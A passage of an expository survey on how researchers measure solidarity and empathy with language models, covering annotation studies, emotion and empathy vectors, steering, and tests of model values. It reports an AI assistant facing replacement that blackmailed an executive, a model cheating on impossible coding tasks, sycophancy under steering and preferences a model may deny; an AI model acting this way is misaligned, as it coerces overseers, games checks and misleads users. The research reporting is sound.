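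For comparison, the researchers also scored each annotator against the consensus of the others. The first test set comes from the original batch, and the historical set is the second batch:

| | Types, first set | Broad labels, first set | Types, historical set | Broad labels, historical set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
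| BERT | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Human reference | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

GPT-5 did about as well as a person at naming the type, but somewhat worse at the broad labels in the first set. The other two models are gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, and BERT, a much smaller and older model that the researchers trained on about 2,000 labelled passages.

GPT-5's lead over people on the types means little. The gap is 0.02, and a gap of about the same size between GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B was well within statistical noise. The researchers also scored models and people slightly differently. They compared models with the final labels, which all the annotators had helped to decide, but compared each annotator with a consensus that left that person out. A score of 0.50 is also low for either a model or a person. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5, but even a perfect reader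 could not score much higher, because the annotators agreed so little on the labels.

The models scored poorly on some labels. On empathic solidarity, GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.48 over both test sets, compared with 0.28 for gpt-oss-120B and only 0.05 for GPT-4. Every model scored zero on empathic anti-solidarity, but only six of the 2,184 passages carry this label, so the zero is weak evidence about what models can recognise. It still lowers each model's average across the ten labels.

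A more worrying error is attributing to speakers a view they are criticising. One speaker mocked the far-right party AfD for being scandalised that foreigners' children received German child benefit, and exclaimed, "What an injustice!" The gpt-oss-120B model missed the sarcasm and labelled the passage anti-solidarity. When the researchers checked the models' anti-solidarity labels for speeches since 2015, they found this error in 7.9 per cent of them. It affects some parties more than others. In speeches since 1990, Qwen-2.5 overestimated the share of anti-solidarity by 18 percentage points for the Greens and 25 points for the Left, largely because members of these parties often quote anti-migrant rhetoric to attack it.

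### Correcting the long-run trend

Historians would mostly use such labels to study how debate changed over time. For that purpose, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors, because systematic errors do not cancel out across thousands of labels as random ones partly do. The models' errors were systematic. They too often labelled passages as having no stance where people found a mild one, and they overstated group-based solidarity at the expense of compassionate solidarity. For example, gpt-oss-120B labelled 32 per cent of the compassionate passages as group-based. In a 2010 speech about the rights of refugee children, all four annotators saw compassionate solidarity, but every model gave the group-based label. The researchers suspect that words such as "rights" and "integration" led the models to this label.

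This bias probably distorted an earlier finding by Kostikova and colleagues, who used GPT-4's labels without correction and concluded that group-based solidarity dominated until the 1990s and then gave way to compassionate solidarity. In the newer, corrected estimates, compassionate solidarity is the main kind for most of the period. The two studies used different models and samples, so the bias may not explain the whole difference.

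The correction uses a method called design-based supervised learning. People label a small sample, models label everything, and the sample shows how far the models are off. Each passage gets a score for each label:

*Ỹ* = *ĝ* + (*R* / *π*)(*Y* − *ĝ*)

In this formula, *ĝ* is a statistical estimate of how people would label the passage, based on the models' labels and the decade. *R* is 1 if people labelled the passage and 0 if they did not, *Y* is the share of annotators who chose the label, and *π* is the proportion of that decade's passages that people labelled.

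Take an invented speech from 1952: "These families lost everything in the war. They have the same right to a home as the rest of us." Two models choose group-based solidarity and one chooses compassionate, so the uncorrected score for compassion is 0.33. From the hand-labelled passages, the estimate takes into account that the models overuse the group-based label, and it raises the score to 0.5. If nobody has labelled the passage, *R* is 0 and the score stays there. But suppose that annotators labelled one passage in ten from that decade, including this one, and that three out of four of them chose compassion. The score becomes

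0.5 + (1 / 0.1)(0.75 − 0.5) = 3.0.

The score of 3 is so large because this passage also represents nine similar ones that nobody labelled, so it is meaningless as a score for one speech. If those nine each score 0.5, the average over all ten is (9 × 0.5 + 3.0) / 10 = 0.75, which is the annotators' figure. The method therefore corrects averages but cannot be used to find which individual labels are wrong. It also depends on the labelled passages being typical of their decade.

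Kostikova and colleagues tested the method 300 times by hiding about four-fifths of the human labels and trying to recover the trend from the rest. Correction reduced the typical error of a committee of three models in a given decade from 22 percentage points to 7 for compassionate solidarity, and from 12 to between 5 and 6 for group-based solidarity. Estimates for rare labels remained unstable because a small sample often contains very few examples of them.

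The corrected figures show high solidarity after the Second World War, mostly towards ethnic Germans driven out of Eastern Europe, and a sharp fall after 2015. In 2015 about 67 per cent of passages expressed solidarity and 16 per cent anti-solidarity. In 2020 the figures were 31 and 61 per cent. Anti-solidarity was also more common than solidarity in 2018, 2019 and 2025, but solidarity was ahead from 2021 to 2024. If the models' clear false alarms were as common in the full record as in the checked sample, anti-solidarity's narrow lead in 2018 would disappear, but its leads in 2019, 2020 and 2025 would remain. The AfD, which entered parliament in 2017, accounts for just over half of the anti-solidarity since 2009, though the conservative CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP also shifted towards anti-solidarity.

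### Labels for expressed empathy

Research on empathy in text has relied heavily on a scheme called EPITOME, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. The scheme covers replies to people who post about their troubles online, and it deals only with expressed empathy. The researchers did not ask the people in distress how the replies felt to them, because they thought this would be difficult and ethically risky. For each reply, annotators decide whether three kinds of empathy are absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). If someone writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack, the scores work like this:

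| Kind | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that only gives advice scores zero on all three. The chatbot that called the tenant's situation frightening would get the top score for interpretation and zero for exploration because it asked no question. Its list of steps would not add to its score.

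A reply can score higher by saying that the writer feels sad, because a strong emotional reaction requires the writer to name a feeling. Annotators cannot check whether the writer has that feeling. Scoring the stated feeling is a reasonable shortcut with human volunteers, since most people who write "I feel really sad for you" presumably feel something. If developers used the same score to train a chatbot, they would reward it for claiming to have feelings.

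To make the labels, Sharma and colleagues hired eight freelancers, trained them over the phone for up to an hour each, and gave them feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. The freelancers then labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from the support network TalkLife and from Reddit, and highlighted the words that led them to each label. Agreement between them, measured by average kappa, was 0.69, higher than earlier studies had reported for empathy in face-to-face therapy.

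The researchers trained a language model on these labels, and it reached a macro-F1 between 0.63 and 0.74, depending on the website and the kind of empathy. Some of its mistakes suggest that it relied on stock phrases. It classified "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation and the offer "Do you want to talk?" as an attempt to explore someone's feelings.

The team also trained a version without the distressed person's post, and its scores were only slightly lower, by between 0.002 and 0.08. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a later study that also found models trained for this task tend to ignore what the person seeking help wrote. A model that can grade a reply for empathy without the original post has learned what empathic replies usually sound like. It might give "This must be terrifying" the highest score even if the person had written that they were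 bored.

### When the teachers disagree

The freelancers may have agreed only because they had the same training, so their high kappa doesn't show that their labels were right. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts to relabel some of the same Reddit exchanges. Measured by a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, the experts agreed well on explorations (median 0.76), less well on emotional reactions (0.53) and poorly on interpretations (0.29). Interpretations are harder to label than questions, which are easy to spot, because whether a reply shows understanding depends on what the reader thinks there was to understand.

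The freelancers found strong interpretations in half of the exchanges, while the experts found them in only a fifth. In another set of conversations, a supporter responded to someone's trouble with a remark that began "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered it dismissive, as did one of four untrained annotators. The other three read it as validating, as showing understanding or as encouraging the person to say more.

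What a model learns from such labels depends on how researchers combine them. Suppose four annotators label each of 100 similar speeches, and each time three choose "compassion" and one chooses "appeal to belonging". A model trained on all the votes will learn to give compassion a probability of about 0.75. If the researchers first take a majority vote, every speech is labelled "compassion", and the model learns to give it a probability close to 1. Anyone who counts that model's labels will find no appeals to belonging, although they made up a quarter of the annotators' labels.

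A majority vote also discards the information that would show why annotators disagreed. The fourth annotator may have been careless, or may have been a different person each time. But if it was always the same person, perhaps one whose family came as refugees, that person could have noticed something the other three missed.

Final labels can make a model look wrong when it agrees with half of the annotators. In a 2019 speech, a member of the German parliament warned that a growing Muslim minority would endanger gay people. Two annotators labelled this group-based anti-solidarity and two labelled it empathic anti-solidarity. The final label was empathic, but all the models chose group-based, so they were all marked wrong on one of only six passages with the empathic anti-solidarity label.

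GPT-5 and the other large models in the German study worked from written definitions and at most one example of each label. The researchers used the annotators' labels mainly to test the models, not to train them. For the trend estimates, Kostikova and colleagues kept the annotators' split votes and compared them with those of their three-model committee. On a scale from 0 (identical votes) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between the committee and the annotators was 0.49, compared with 0.45 between two random halves of the annotators. The models' disagreements therefore resembled human ones to some extent. But combining the models did not remove the errors they shared. All three were wrong in two-thirds of the cases that the committee's majority vote got wrong.

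Expert labels are not necessarily the better standard either. Kumar and colleagues found that large language models agreed with experts much more closely than untrained annotators did, with a median kappa of 0.60 against 0.20. But where the labels could be compared with ratings by the people who had sought support, the untrained annotators came closer to those ratings than the experts did on six of nine questions. The researchers suspect that the untrained annotators and the support seekers were both being polite. Another possibility is that experts look for good technique, while people in trouble are glad that anyone answered.

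*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) describes deliberately choosing two annotators without medical training, on the grounds that patients and clinicians often rate a clinician's empathy differently. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), three assessors compared a model's empathy scores with those of paid annotators, without knowing which was which, and preferred the model's in 18 of 20 cases. The assessors had co-authored the paper and the cases were those with the largest disagreements, so the result is better evidence for using models to catch careless labels than for letting them define empathy.

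### Recognising a stance and taking one

A model can label a speech "compassionate solidarity" without taking the migrants' side. People who write with a model's help can also produce the right words without the attitude behind them. Sharma and colleagues asked three volunteers to rewrite replies to people in distress using feedback from the team's empathy model, and the average score rose from 0.8 to 3.0 out of 6. One original reply had only recommended meditation for controlling anxiety. In the new version, the writer claimed to have struggled with the same thing and to be pained to hear about it. The model would have given the reply the same score whether or not this was true.

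## What is found inside models: emotion and empathy vectors

A reply can score highly for empathy regardless of its writer's attitude, so we can learn little from the scores about how the reply was produced. With a language model, researchers can examine part of that process by looking for directions in its internal activations that correlate with fear or concern, then steering the model along them to see how its replies change.

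The search for such directions predates language models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, traces it to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who found in the 1950s that people's ratings of words vary mainly by how good or bad and how active the words seem. In 2016 and 2017, Hollis and colleagues recovered the good–bad dimension from word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier programs learned for single words. Radford and colleagues then trained a network only to predict the next character of a text, and found a single unit that tracked sentiment and affected the text the network wrote. Researchers have since found finer moral distinctions than good and bad, such as care and loyalty, in the vectors of language models.

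### The 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues used stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compute vectors for 171 emotion words, including "loving", "compassionate", "sympathetic" and "empathetic". The model wrote stories for every emotion on the same 100 topics and was told not to use the emotion word or a synonym. One topic was a tenant who receives an eviction notice. Because the model wrote about this topic for all 171 emotions, the subject of eviction contributes about equally to each emotion's average and largely cancels out when the researchers subtract the average across all the emotions.

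They began averaging at the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear, and mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They also recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed the main patterns in that activity from each vector, because patterns unrelated to emotion could otherwise affect the readings.

The researchers then wrote twelve messages that each suggested an emotion without naming it. The message about the eviction notice was meant to suggest "desperate", and others described a dog's death, a break-in and a daughter's first steps. The vectors generally matched the intended emotion, but "loving" was active for all twelve messages. Sofroniew and colleagues connect this with the model's tendency to give empathetic replies. In another test, "loving" became more active between the end of the user's message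 and the start of the reply for all eight messages, even when the user had only learned that 3,000-year-old honey was still edible. The vector therefore seems to reflect the assistant's usual manner more than a recognition that someone needs help.

Similar vectors turn up in other models. In Claude, the vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, and this ordering correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of 45 emotion words. Hollowell repeated the procedure with 205,200 new stories on Gemma-2-27B, a Google model not trained as an assistant, and got 0.72. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. Matching people's ratings is a fairly easy test, however. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 in the vectors that Gemma looks up for single tokens, before any layer has mixed in the context,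 so part of what an emotion vector captures is the ordinary meaning of words.

### Whose feeling, and for how long

Affective empathy requires knowing whose feeling it is, and Claude's emotion vectors partly encode this. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen mood. From these they extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. For any given emotion, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the model can represent a frightened user separately from a frightened assistant. But the vectors changed little when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and they found none specific to the assistant's own emotions, because the model uses the same representations for the assistant, the user and a character in a novel.

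The vectors also respond to situations that the user has misjudged. In one message, a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user was still cheerful. A program that only matched the user's mood would have missed the danger. Adam Smith described something similar in people, who blush for a man who doesn't know he is behaving badly. But Smith's spectator also feels the embarrassment, while the test measured only the part of sympathy that involves understanding the situation.

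Claude's emotion vectors mostly tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and when the model was writing a story, they tracked its characters' emotions. Human moods usually last longer than a sentence. To look for something similarly lasting in the model, the researchers trained a separate probe on dialogues in which a speaker had a given emotion but might hide it or talk about something else. The probe chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of new cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

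A lasting state could still exist in a form these methods miss. But the model may not need one, because it can use the earlier text whenever it produces a new word. It could sound worried about the tenant for an hour by working out the worry again each time, unlike a person, whose worry about a friend usually persists.

### Vectors that change behaviour

To study preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They had the model choose between each pair, in both orders, and converted the 4,032 answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted scored 2,465 and helping with the fraud scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.71. Those that activated the "hostile" vector more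 strongly tended to rank lower, with a correlation of −0.74.

These correlations might arise only because people describe pleasant activities in pleasant words. The researchers therefore steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was evenly matched with another would then win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and about 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the steering effects closely followed the original correlations (r = 0.85).

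This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices. The intervention was large, though, with each added vector half as long as a typical activation vector in the model. The model also never had to carry out an activity or give anything up for it. The experiment therefore tested stated preferences, and revealing a value would require a harder test.

In a simulated office, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at a tenth of the strength used for the preferences raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding "calm" reduced it to zero. In programming tasks with no honest solution, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70 per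 cent when steered strongly towards it. In some of these cases, its written reasoning stayed composed throughout.

Results like these are the reason for the term "functional emotions". But the patterns behind them may represent situations rather than emotions, an alternative that *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises in its title. The "desperate" vector, for example, might stand for the kind of situation in which people get desperate. The difference may hardly matter for predicting blackmail, but it matters more for empathy, because recognising that the tenant is in a desperate situation is different from responding to the tenant's despair.

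The result most relevant to empathy is that steering the model towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters and was scared to paint. Without steering, the model politely explained how people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With "loving" added, it told the user that their art "connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding" and closed with a yellow heart. With "loving" subtracted, it gave much the same explanation as the unsteered model, but more bluntly.

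A friend who cared about the painter would probably have answered more like the unsteered model. The "loving" vector thus seems to promote affectionate and approving language, which can work against empathic concern. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the emotional profile of a trusted adviser, who delivers honest criticism warmly. If that is right, a developer who simply increased activity along a warm direction would make the chatbot more agreeable but worse at giving advice.

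### A nearly perfect probe for empathy

The emotion vectors include one for "empathetic", but other researchers have looked for empathy more directly. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defines empathy as a willingness to set aside a requested goal to meet someone's need, which is closer to empathic concern than to shared feeling. Two commercial models wrote 50 pairs of texts based on five game scenarios. In one scenario, a player collecting coins sees someone being harassed. The models were instructed to prioritise human well-being in one text of each pair and efficiency in the other.

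For each of three small models, Cadile computed a difference-of-means direction from 35 of the pairs and tested it as a probe on the other 15. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen empathic text higher than a randomly chosen non-empathic one. Guessing gives 0.5, and at the best layer the three probes scored between 0.996 and 1. These figures are less precise than they look, because 15 texts of each kind allow only 225 comparisons, and a score of 0.996 means the probe ranked one of them wrongly.

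Cadile also tested 100 random directions in one of the models. Their scores averaged 0.50, as expected, but with a standard deviation of 0.24. Chance alone, with 15 texts of each kind, would give about 0.11. The spread was probably wider because the two kinds of text differed in so many ways that a random direction often picked up one of the differences. One random direction in twenty scored above roughly 0.86. A perfect score is still better than that, but it is much easier to reach when the texts differ in vocabulary, tone and subject as well as in empathy.

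Cadile removed 41 words such as "compassion" from the test texts, and in one model the probe's score for telling the texts apart stayed at 1. This rules out the most obvious keywords as the explanation, but a text about maximising points still reads very differently from one about helping a victim. The values the probe gave the texts were all negative, though less so for empathic texts, and Cadile suggests that it may measure the absence of task focus. The negative sign is weak evidence for this, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The instructions for writing the texts are better evidence, since they contrasted empathy only with efficiency.

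The probes from different models also scored texts differently. On 12 new texts, the scores from the probe for Microsoft's Phi-3 correlated at 0.71 with the texts' empathy ratings, but the scores from the other two models' probes barely correlated with Phi-3's (−0.06 and 0.18). Cadile attributes this to each model having its own internal coordinates. That would explain why a direction from one model is useless inside another, but each probe here could only be applied to its own model, because the models' vectors differ in length. If all three probes measured empathy, they should have ranked the texts similarly whatever their coordinates. Either 12 texts were too few to show this, or the probes measured different things.

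Other work shows that a probe can easily find something near the intended concept instead of the concept itself. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined parts of a Llama model that a probe had picked out as representing emotions. The part labelled excitement promoted words such as "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the part labelled boredom promoted words about waiting. Hollowell ran the 171 Gemma vectors over about 47,000 documents and found that 90 were most active on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word. A patent for a combustion engine was among the passages that most strongly activated both the "desperate" and "surprised" vectors. Most of the surrounding passages did fit the emotion, so the vectors could help someone find emotional text, but not identify which word carries the emotion.

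Cadile's steering had an average success rate of 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 62 per cent in Phi-3. In Dolphin, a Llama model without safety training, adding the empathy direction succeeded 94 per cent of the time, but subtracting it produced empty or repetitive text. In one Qwen example, subtracting the direction produced text that prioritised collecting coins, while adding it produced a statement that the model would step in to protect the victim. The coins were imaginary, so the model gave up nothing real by producing that statement.

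### How far steering moves the score

*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) tests more carefully whether researchers can also use a direction that they can read. It covers two of the kinds of expressed empathy in the EPITOME scheme, emotional reactions and interpretations, which Jisun treats as affective and cognitive respectively. For each kind, Jisun compared 100 exchanges labelled high with 100 labelled low in three models. Both directions still separated the groups after a correction for surface wording.

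Jisun then added the affective direction while the models answered 50 prompts, and a classifier scored the replies from 0 to 2. To judge the size of the effect, Jisun compared it with a natural gap, the difference between a model's ordinary scores on emotional prompts and on neutral ones:

| Model | Natural gap | Gain from steering | Gain as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.10 | 0.29 | 26% |
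| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | 0.11 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.29 | 0.05 | 4% |

For Llama, the gain appeared only at a layer where the direction was more mixed up with surface wording. For Gemma, tripling the steering strength did not help. For Qwen, the direction had a larger effect than any of 12 random directions, and steering changed the replies substantially, so weak steering does not explain the small gain.

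The natural gap is a high standard for comparison. Most of the prompts were emotional, and the models already answered these warmly, which left little room for improvement. This cannot fully explain the result, because the neutral prompts left plenty of room and steering barely changed their scores. Perhaps the direction strengthens warmth where the conversation already calls for it but cannot create it in an answer to a factual question, which would be a sensible limitation for a chatbot.

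Adding the cognitive direction produced no measurable change in any model. Jisun does not conclude that the direction has no effect, because the measurement was too coarse to detect one. In a check with 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how much specific understanding they showed, the classifier could not reliably identify the reply that showed more. It also never used the middle score on 617 test items. The two language models that served as judges agreed only weakly with each other, much as Kumar and colleagues' experts had disagreed about interpretations.

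Jisun did find a cognitive effect in one other experiment. Removing the cognitive direction from every layer of Gemma lowered the classifier's score for interpretations from 0.31 to 0.11. The replies also became about a third shorter, but most of the drop in score remained after adjusting for length. This suggests that Gemma uses something along that direction when it expresses understanding, although the other two models showed no such drop.

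Nobody knows whether readers would notice any of these changes. Jisun first tested six volunteers on pairs of replies in which one was deliberately warmer. They picked the warmer reply in 23 of 42 judgements, close to chance, so they could not be relied on to judge the steered replies. Steering more selectively may work better than adding a direction throughout the text. In a study Jisun cites, *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025), steering only the layers and words that most affected a behaviour outperformed steering everywhere, and human raters' evaluations were positive.

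### Three directions that overlap

If empathy has several parts, developers might hope to adjust them separately, for example to make a chatbot ask more questions without becoming more effusive. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, tested this with all three EPITOME kinds: emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. They computed a direction for each with the difference-of-means formula:

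*v* = (1 / *n*) Σ *h*(*p*ᵢ) − (1 / *m*) Σ *h*(*q*ⱼ)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are replies that show the quality, *q*₁ to *q*ₘ are replies that do not, and *h* is the model's vector at the end of a reply. Ha and colleagues used 100 replies of each kind. Suppose instead that there are only four possible replies to the tenant, and that a toy model gives each one a number for warmth and a number for understanding:

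| Reply | Vector |
|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry." | (4, 0) |
| "You must dread every knock at the door." | (0, 4) |
| "Ring the housing office tomorrow." | (0, 0) |
| "I'm so sorry. You must dread every knock at the door." | (4, 4) |

We first leave out the long reply. Only "I'm so sorry" shows an emotional reaction, and the other two replies average (0, 2), so the emotional direction is (4, 0) − (0, 2) = (4, −2). Likewise, the interpretation direction is (0, 4) − (2, 0) = (−2, 4). The cosine between them is −16 / 20 = −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. Adding the emotional direction to a reply at (2, 3) gives (6, 1), a reply with more warmth and less understanding.

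Including the long reply changes the emotional direction to (4, 2) − (0, 2) = (4, 0) and the direction for interpretation to (2, 4) − (2, 0) = (0, 4). These are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, so steering along one no longer affects the other. The model still represents replies in the same way; only the choice of examples has changed.

In the three real models that Ha and colleagues studied, the directions for emotional reactions and explorations were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.13. The direction for interpretations partly opposed both, with cosines of −0.25 to −0.32 with emotional reactions and −0.45 to −0.53 with explorations. As in the toy example, some of this opposition came from the choice of examples. When the researchers matched the groups in Llama so that they differed only in the target quality, the cosines for interpretations shrank from about −0.4 to between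 −0.12 and −0.14. People who write supportive replies may tend either to interpret or to ask questions, and the directions partly reflect that habit.

Adding each direction raised its own score in every model, but there were side effects. In Llama, the exploration direction raised explorations by 0.57 on the scale from 0 to 2 and lowered emotional reactions by 0.23. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so their cosine would not predict this drop. The researchers suggest that questions take up space that sympathy would have filled. At the standard dose, the emotional reactions direction raised its own score by only 0.08 to 0.12, which fits Jisun's results.

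The gains for interpretations were larger, but they depend on which model scores the replies. The classifier gave Llama's unsteered replies an average of 0.46 out of 2, while GPT-5-mini, following the scheme's own instructions, gave the same replies 1.88. By GPT-5-mini's scores, the standard dose of steering barely improved interpretations in any model. In one exchange, someone wrote about lying on the grass on the way home and recommended a break from electronics. The steered reply agreed and added some remarks about nature's calming effects. It was friendly but showed almost no understanding of the person who wrote the post, yet the classifier raised the score from 0 to 2.

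Ha and colleagues also changed the models' empathy by telling each model that it was, for example, a cynical person, an engineer or a psychotherapist. They compared the results with those for "a person". The cynical persona lowered emotional reactions by between 0.39 and 0.74, far more than most steering did. On average, only 2.6 to 3.1 per cent of the squared change that personas made to internal activity lay along the three empathy directions. A persona that moved the activity by 10 units would therefore move it about 1.7 units within the space of those directions, since 1.7² is about 3 per cent of 10².

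The 97 per cent that the directions miss is not all empathy, because telling a model that it is an engineer also changes its vocabulary, interests and style, and most of that has nothing to do with sympathy. The directions do capture something, since three random directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions would capture only about 0.07 per cent. However, the personas changed the emotional scores a lot while moving the model only slightly along the emotional direction. A model can evidently become colder in ways that this direction does not capture, so a developer who monitored only that direction could miss the change.

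### Whether a direction could be evidence of care

Suppose the company behind the tenant's chatbot publishes a graph in which the "loving" vector becomes more active as the chatbot answers, and says the graph proves its product cares. Together with a steering experiment, the graph could show that a representation of warmth helps produce the warm reply. That alone would refute the idea that the chatbot only retrieves stock phrases.

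Measuring emotion vectors could not distinguish a caring assistant from a model playing a caring character, because the same vectors are active for characters in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. An actor can also feel real grief on stage without caring about anyone in the audience. The researchers make no claim about whether the model feels anything.

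The graph also would not show that the tenant gets good help. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude before and after its training as an assistant on a message from a user who said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The "empathetic" and "loving" vectors were highly active in both versions. The earlier version voiced some concern but offered to help while "maintaining our special connection", and the finished version called the isolation a warning sign. The finished version gave the better advice, and its "gloomy" vector was more active.

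A test of concern would have to make helping interfere with a goal the model is pursuing. Researchers could give the model a goal that its training rewards, have it encounter someone in need, and measure whether removing an empathy direction makes it less likely to stop and help. Cadile's scenarios have this structure, but the models only wrote about what they would do.

None of these researchers looked for a solidarity direction. They could compute one from the German parliamentary speeches by subtracting the average vector of the anti-solidarity passages from the average vector of the solidarity passages. It would probably capture how politicians talk when they call for helping migrants, but also much about party and period. Steering with it might make the chatbot speak up for the tenant. If the landlord then asked the same chatbot to draft the next eviction letter, it might speak up for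 the tenant again or simply write the letter. Researchers would have to observe what it does to find out.

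## Whether models behave as if they had values

Suppose a landlord asks a tenant's chatbot to draft an eviction letter, and it refuses. The refusal could come from a value, if the chatbot consistently treats the tenant's welfare as a reason to act, even when that means giving up something else. It could also be a trained response to the word "eviction", or the chatbot could be imitating the decent people whose writing it learned from.

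These explanations predict different behaviour. A habit tied to one word should not appear if the landlord instead asks for a "notice of non-renewal" with the same effect. An imitation should change if he first tells the model to play a ruthless property manager. A value should persist through both changes, and should still affect the model's behaviour when acting on it interferes with another goal. Most experiments so far have tried only one or two of these three changes.

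### Are preferences stable?

The best-known evidence for values in models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and told them to answer only "A" or "B". By repeating the questions and swapping the order, they estimated how often each model would choose one outcome over another, and fitted this formula to the results:

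*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

*μ* is the model's average rating of an outcome, *σ* is how much that rating varies, and Φ uses the normal curve to convert the result into a probability. Suppose "the tenant keeps her flat" has a *μ* of 1.5, "the landlord earns an extra month's rent" has a *μ* of 0.5, and both have a *σ* of 0.7. The difference between the two averages is 1, and dividing it by 0.99 gives about 1.01, so the model should choose the tenant keeping her flat about 84 per cent of the time.

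The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

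These results show that the answers are not arbitrary. But a model that ranked outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sound, or that imitated one consistent character, would also avoid cycles. The rankings of different models also grew more alike as the models got larger, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. This is consistent with the models imitating a common source, although people who grow up in the same place also tend to share values.

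Their most disturbing result concerned how models trade some people's lives against others'. For each country, they fitted a curve to the model's ratings of saving *N* lives there:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

If *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, then one Japanese life rates as highly as ten American ones, because ln 10 is about 2.3. They found roughly this ratio for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

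Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question format had produced this result. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 of the same countries. When it had to state a preference, it again favoured some countries. When they added the option "No preference", it chose that in every comparison.

The neutral answer isn't decisive either, because a model trained to avoid offence might choose it by default. A better test would keep the neutral option but set ten American lives against one Japanese life. A model that valued lives equally would save the ten. If it still chose "No preference", it would probably just be avoiding comparisons between nationalities. If it saved the one, the original finding would look much stronger.

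Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the responses by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. The contrast closest to solidarity was between individualist and collectivist letters. Ratings on this contrast did not change significantly when the models had to give reasons, but they did when the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. We would expect an assigned role to affect the ratings if the models were imitating people, though people in those roles might also read a letter differently from one another.

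The two studies can be reconciled because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over different orders, and a model can have a stable average even if its answer to a single question changes with the order. But the tenant gets only one answer, and if the chatbot's advice depended on whether she mentioned the rent or her children first, it would be hard to say that the chatbot consistently treated her welfare as a reason. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also relied on choices between pairs of activities, so it is similarly unclear whether the preferences would hold in a different format.

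### Sharing points

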